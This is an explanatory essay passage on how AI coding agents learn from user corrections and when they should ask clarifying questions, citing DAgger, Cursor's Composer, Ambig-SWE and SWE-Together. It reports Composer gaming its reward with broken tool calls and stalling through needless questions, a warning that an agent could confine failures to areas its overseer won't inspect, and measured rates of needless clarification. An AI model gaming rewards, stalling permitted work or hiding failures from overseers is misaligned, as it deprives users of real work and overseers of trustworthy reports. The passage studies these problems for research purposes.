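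The main reason for caution is that the users were simulated. One model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, wrote and ran TellOnce's checks, and scored the final results. If this model tends to overlook a violation, both the check and the score could miss it. The team compared its simulation method with 790 moments from the work of five real AI researchers. The method predicted well when a person would object, but its feedback identified the preference behind the objection in only 67% of those cases. TellOnce also used extra computation, which the comparison doesn't adjust for.

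Another test used feedback about doing the task correctly. After learning from 60 programming tasks, agents with TellOnce scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher on their first attempts at 49 new tasks. After further conversation with a simulated user, the advantage was 0.6 points for Luna and 5.4 points for Sol.

More rules also make the applicable ones harder to find. When the library grew from 47 to 497 rules, the share of applicable rules that the system selected fell from 93% to 80%. The installable versions of TellOnce also intervene differently from the experimental one. In Claude Code, for instance, checks that depend on meaning can only produce an alert to guide later work.

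### Learning from one's own mistakes

Training can change what a model does without further reminders, but the choice of examples matters. If a model learns only by copying an expert, its training data contain few of the situations that its own mistakes create. For example, careful analysts' work might not include a survey file that has already lost 360 rows, so an agent trained on that work might never learn to notice the loss and restore the rows.

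Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in 2011. Suppose a task has *T* steps and a model that copies an expert has a probability *ε* of making a mistake at each step, measured in the situations the expert meets. In the worst case, the extra cost of its mistakes grows in proportion to

*T*²*ε*

because one early mistake can spoil every later step. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), lets the model attempt the task and asks the expert what to do in the situations the model gets into. It adds the answers to the earlier examples, retrains the model and repeats the cycle. If the expert can recover cheaply from any single mistake, and the model learns to match the expert in these situations too, the cost grows only in proportion to

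*Tε*

The table compares two hypothetical models that each make a new mistake at one step in 1,000. One gets every step wrong after its first mistake, and the other recovers at the next step.

| Steps in the task | Average wrong steps without recovery | Average wrong steps with immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the damage in the middle column but only doubles it in the last.

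This is a good argument for training agents on corrections of their own work as well as on polished examples. But DAgger assumes an expert who can supply the right action in each situation the model reaches. An agent's user comments on a few steps at most, and she can't correct a mistake she hasn't noticed.

### Training on live use

Cursor trains its coding model Composer in a five-hour cycle, and each version learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. This resembles DAgger, except that Composer learns from rewards instead of an expert's answers. Cursor describes the reward signal as noisy and says training needs large batches to make progress.

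Cursor tested the approach on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions in live use. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These results, on the company's own measures, suggest that the average user is slightly better off, but they don't show whether any particular correction lasted.

A message can also teach the model more than whether the user was satisfied. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a longer answer, and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method has the model recalculate how likely each word of its original answer is, this time with the complaint included. If a word becomes less likely, training makes the model less likely to use it. In the survey case, `dropna()` would probably become less likely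 once the researcher's correction was included.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) proposes similar training for personal agents. It extracts two signals from each reply, one that evaluates what the agent did and one that indicates what it should do differently. Training runs in the background while the agent keeps working.

Training a model on one person's feedback could suit her preferences well, but a shared model has to serve people who disagree. An analyst sometimes wants to drop incomplete rows, so a model that learned never to do it would be worse for that analyst. The researcher also can't find her correction in the weights or undo it separately, so a rule about her own surveys is better kept in a file.

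### When careless approvals become training data

Live feedback is useful for training only if people's reactions reflect the quality of the work. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a system that calculates the reward directly from whether the user accepted or rejected the agent's output. But the tests of permission prompts showed that many people accept things they haven't read carefully.

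Suppose an action gets a reward of 1 if the user approves it and 0 if the user refuses, and that users approve 97% of sound actions and 86% of harmful ones. These rates are close to the approval rates for ordinary prompts in Claude Code and for the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Sound actions then get an average reward of 0.97 and harmful ones 0.86, so training still favours sound actions, but only by 0.11. If users refused 90% of the harmful actions, the difference would be 0.87, about eight times as large.

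So careless approval mostly weakens the signal. But the signal reverses if something other than quality gains people's approval. If a confident explanation raised approval of a harmful action to 98%, that action would receive more reward than a sound one without the explanation. Mitchell and colleagues, who described this feedback loop, note that it can arise without developers intending it. They also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

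Silent mistakes may give training no signal. An edit can stay in a user's code because it is right or because nobody has read it, and a user who misses an error has no reason to send a dissatisfied message. If the researcher had accepted the $42,000 figure, the script with `dropna()` would have looked like a success on both measures.

Cursor's model Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's post. It made broken tool calls, which avoided a negative reward, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. This shows that training on live use can reward unwanted behaviour, though not that any agent has learned to take advantage of tired users.

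Mitchell and colleagues would allow preference-based training only if developers audit approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the agent. Developers could plant errors in the agent's work to measure this. If a user had recently approved several planted errors, her other approvals would deserve little weight. Her specific corrections would still be worth keeping, because she must have looked at the work to describe a problem, though she may be wrong about its cause.

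## Whether the agent should ask or the person should notice

A stored rule can keep a mistake from happening again, but the first time, either the agent has to ask or the person has to notice. The researcher found the deleted rows only because $42,000 looked too high to her. If the agent had asked how to treat people who skipped a question, she could have answered in a sentence.

Agents can ask too little or too much. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, a user wants code to "organize" a list of records. CodeLlama-70B, an older model, sorted the records by ID in ascending order without asking. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the records, then about the ID, and took three turns to reach the sorting order. GPT-5 Coder immediately asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order.

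Every question the agent asks takes attention that the user also needs for reviewing its work. If people approve permission prompts without reading them, they may well answer the twentieth question of the day by picking the first option.

### When a question is worth its cost

The rule for approval prompts also applies to questions, with *p* now the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. If the user's answer settles the question, *q* drops out, and asking is worthwhile when the expected loss from a wrong guess, *p* × *L*, is greater than *c*, the loss from interrupting her.

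If an interruption again costs a dollar, or about a minute of the researcher's time, the half hour she spent on the deleted rows cost $30. At those prices, the agent should ask about the rows if its chance of guessing wrong is more than one in 30. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Open choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
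| Whether the mean covers people who skipped another question | 50% | $30 | $15 | Yes |
| Whether to round the mean to the nearest $100 or $1,000 | 50% | $1 | $0.50 | No |
| Whether to overwrite last year's figure in a shared database | 2% | $10,000 | $200 | Yes |

A wrong guess costs $30 only if she notices it. If she notices only half the time, and an unnoticed wrong mean costs $1,000, the average cost of a wrong guess rises to $515. So the worse people are at catching mistakes, the more an agent should ask.

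The agent also needs some idea of *p* and *L*. After reading five rows, it couldn't tell whether two people or 360 had left gaps. Counting them takes almost no time and lets the agent ask a better question: "240 people gave an income but skipped something else. Including them lowers the mean from $42,000 to $39,000. Should I?" When both versions are this quick to compute, the agent could also report both without stopping.

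*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) puts part of this rule into a prompt. Before acting, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and if the rating reaches a set threshold, it must ask the user for clarification. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference she didn't state. The agent rates its confidence in the action separately, which makes sense because it can run `dropna()` correctly and still be wrong about what she wanted.

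But the rating covers only *p*. If it were an accurate probability, the right threshold would be *c* / *L*, which is one in 30 for the missing answers and one in 10,000 for the database. An agent that uses a single threshold for everything will ask too often about rounding or too rarely about the database.

### Removing information to see whether agents ask

Most research on this uses programming tasks, because tests can show whether the answers to an agent's questions helped. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with SWE-bench Verified, 500 real issues from Python projects that human annotators had judged complete enough to solve. GPT-4o shortened each issue, cutting code snippets and error messages in particular. It also played the user, with access to the full issue and the locations of the files that needed changing. If the issue didn't contain an answer, the simulated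 user said so.

Six models almost never asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When the instructions required them to ask, all six solved more of the shortened issues than they did without any answers, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figure was 54%.

The answers were valuable, but the models were bad at judging when they needed them. The team gave agents a random mix of full and shortened issues and encouraged them to ask questions to one of three degrees. Each cell below gives the share of shortened issues on which the agent failed to ask, followed by the share of full issues on which it asked needlessly.

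| Model | "Ask if anything is unclear" | "Check that you have everything" | "Asking is critical to success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

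Moving Claude Sonnet 3.5 from the first instruction to the second made it miss fewer incomplete requests but ask more unnecessary questions. If 100 of 1,000 requests were incomplete, the agent would catch 72 more of them but also interrupt 216 users whose requests were clear. If each of those 288 interruptions cost a dollar, each extra gap caught would cost $4. That is worth paying if a wrong guess costs $30, though the agent might have guessed right on some of the 72 without asking.

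The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about implementation details that a user wouldn't know. Haiku asked three questions regardless of the issue. When forced to ask, Qwen asked about 50% more questions than Sonnet 4 but got roughly the same amount of information.

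These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates are out of date. The test was also easier than real work in some ways. The shortened issues looked very different from the full ones, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may have been more cooperative than a real one. They also counted only questions in the first three turns, whereas in the survey case the gap appears only after the agent has opened the file.

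In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for gaps and another write the code. This resembles the monitors that surface hidden decisions, except that the question can come before the work. On another incomplete version of SWE-bench Verified, the two-agent system solved 69.4% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. Edwards and Schuster report that the system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which fits the cost rule.

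*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this method still often misses necessary questions. The paper's own method looks broadly for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions, it struck the best balance of the methods compared, on agents built with four models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also did better than Claude Code and OpenHands, an open-source agent, when all three used the same model. These results come from the method's developers and cover a single benchmark.

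An agent could also learn which missing information matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information reduces success on software tasks, and uses the results to train a model to ask questions. This is one way to estimate *L*, although a failed test is only part of the harm a wrong guess can do.

### Questions that nobody needed

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied the opposite fault, asking for clarification when a request is already clear. For example, a user tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft she means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. They write in the introduction that the models studied ask unnecessarily on 82–93% of clear requests, but their detailed results show 84–90% for four of the five models and about 36% for the fifth, Phi-4.

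Those rates come from small models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and don't describe agents in general. The researchers needed models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, and only five of 13 candidates qualified. Of the other eight, three asked every time, two almost never asked, and three couldn't keep to the required reply format.

The aim was to use a supervisor's interventions to find the part of the model's computation that produced the needless question:

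1. A rule-based program stood in for the human overseer. It knew which item each request meant, so it could flag a needless question and supply the right action.
2. The researchers trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity just before it replies. One predicted whether the model was about to ask, and the other whether the request was ambiguous.
3. They changed the activity along the direction that the first probe had identified, pushing it towards and past the values typical of direct action, and checked whether the model still asked.

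This turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into actions, depending on the model. Random changes affected at most one case in 74. In four models, the second probe could detect that a request was clear even when the model went on to ask about it. Altering that signal made almost no difference in the two models where the researchers tried it. Better detection of ambiguity would probably not help these models, because they already contain the information and their decision to ask doesn't depend on it. Phi-4's needless questions, by contrast, came with internal signs of uncertainty.

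Zavattari and colleagues then built a gate that changed the activity only when the probes indicated a clear request and an imminent question. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B in three runs of 200 new requests. Without the gate, the simulated overseer, which watched only some of the requests, intervened 67, 65 and 72 times. The gate reduced these counts to 9, 0 and 2. With an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, the counts were 80, 66 and 82.

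The gate also suppressed a few questions that the model should have asked. Across all requests in the three runs, watched or not, it removed about 220 needless questions and added nine cases of acting on an ambiguous request. The simulated overseer gives both errors the same weight. By these counts, the gate is worth using only if guessing on an ambiguous request is less than about 25 times as bad as asking a needless question. In the survey example, guessing was 30 times as bad.

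Making the change permanent was less reliable. The researchers retrained each model on the overseer's corrections, once adjusting only the layers around the place they had found and once adjusting all layers. On Qwen, the narrow version met every target, while the broad version removed too many legitimate questions. On the other models, the broad version usually worked and the narrow one mostly failed, leaving gemma-2-2b never asking. The researchers wrote down two rules for predicting which version would suit a model, and both were wrong.

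Repeated questions were a different problem with a much simpler solution. In 45–67% of cases, three models asked a question, received the answer and asked again. In the two models that the researchers retested, this stopped completely once the harness included the agent's earlier question in the context. This is a reason to check what an agent can read before trying to retrain it.

Two people, one of them the first author, checked samples of the overseer's verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them. This is evidence that the labels are accurate for one-line requests about three items. A real supervisor may step in because she has changed her mind, which would make her interventions harder to learn from.

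### What users do when the agent doesn't ask

The largest public record of such interventions is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories, whose developers had agreed to log their work with agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 46%, so they objected in about half of all turns. Anthropic's own study had found that Claude Code stopped to ask much more often.

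The team divided users' pushback into corrections (in one case, the agent had overlooked an available data field), outright rejections of its work, and reports that something didn't work. Users also interrupted the agent over basic mistakes. When one user asked for a change to a README file, the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

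Asking could have prevented only some of the objections, so they don't show that the agent should have asked in half of all turns. No question would have prevented an ordinary bug, and the "correction" label also covers users who changed their minds. If a question could have prevented one objection in five, the agent would have needed to ask in about ten more turns out of every 100, and to identify exactly those turns. The 46% is also approximate, because a language model assigned the labels and agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback.

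Users often interrupted the agent just as it was about to move from planning to action. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning, although that tool made up only 0.1% of all calls. Some of these users may simply have been rejecting the plan. Either way, they redirected the agent before it had changed any code.

The developers in this record are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. The record also leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned and every bad assumption a user accepted without noticing. It is good evidence of how much people correct agents, but not of how much correction was needed.

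### Measuring correction apart from success

Two agents can finish the same task equally well while one needs far more help. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measure that difference. They rebuilt 109 tasks from 11,260 recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat. A language model plays the original user. After each of the agent's turns it either stays silent, which is the default, or sends a message based on what the real user had wanted. Another model classifies the messages, and each run gets a score for user correction:

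*N* (corrections) + 0.2 × *N* (nudges)

A correction states that something is wrong, while a nudge only raises a doubt. "Are you sure about 640 people?" followed by "You dropped people who gave an income" would score 1.2. The benchmark scores the finished code separately.

| Model | Tasks solved per attempt | User correction per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
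| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Models that solved more tasks needed less correction, with a correlation of −0.92 across the seven models. The match isn't exact, so measuring correction still adds some information. GLM-5.1 solved fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 but needed slightly less correction. Even the best model needed more than one correction per task.

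The score is a weaker measure of whether an agent asks well. It doesn't count background information from the user, so an agent that asked twenty needless questions could still appear to need little correction. It also doesn't count wrong assumptions that the simulated user overlooks. Wu and colleagues note that their simulated user can't interrupt the agent during a turn and that the benchmark contains few ambiguous tasks, where asking matters most.

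### A trial that counts both errors

To compare asking with noticing, researchers would have to count harmful assumptions and needless interruptions in the same field trial. People who already use agents could take part with their own work. For each task, the software would randomly set the agent to never ask, to ask about every gap it finds, or to ask only when it estimates that a wrong guess would be worse than an interruption.

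After each task, a reviewer would go through the trace and show the user the agent's choices and their effects. The user would mark the choices she would have made differently and say whether she had already noticed them. She would also mark any question the agent had asked that it could have answered itself or whose answer made no difference.

Counting only one kind of error could lead to the wrong choice, as these invented results for 100 tasks show:

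| Policy | Harmful assumptions | Questions | Total cost at $30 per assumption | Total cost at $300 per assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 12 | 0 | $360 | $3,600 |
| Ask about every gap | 3 | 150 | $240 | $1,050 |
| Ask when the estimated cost justifies it | 5 | 30 | $180 | $1,530 |

The selective policy is cheapest when a wrong assumption costs $30, but asking about everything is cheapest when it costs $300. Researchers would therefore need to record the cost of each mistake as well as the number of mistakes.

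The trial would need about 430 tasks under each policy to detect a fall from 10% to 5% in the share of tasks with a harmful assumption, and more if each person contributed several tasks. It should also run for weeks, because people may answer an agent's questions carefully on the first day but click through them as easily as permission prompts by the thirtieth.
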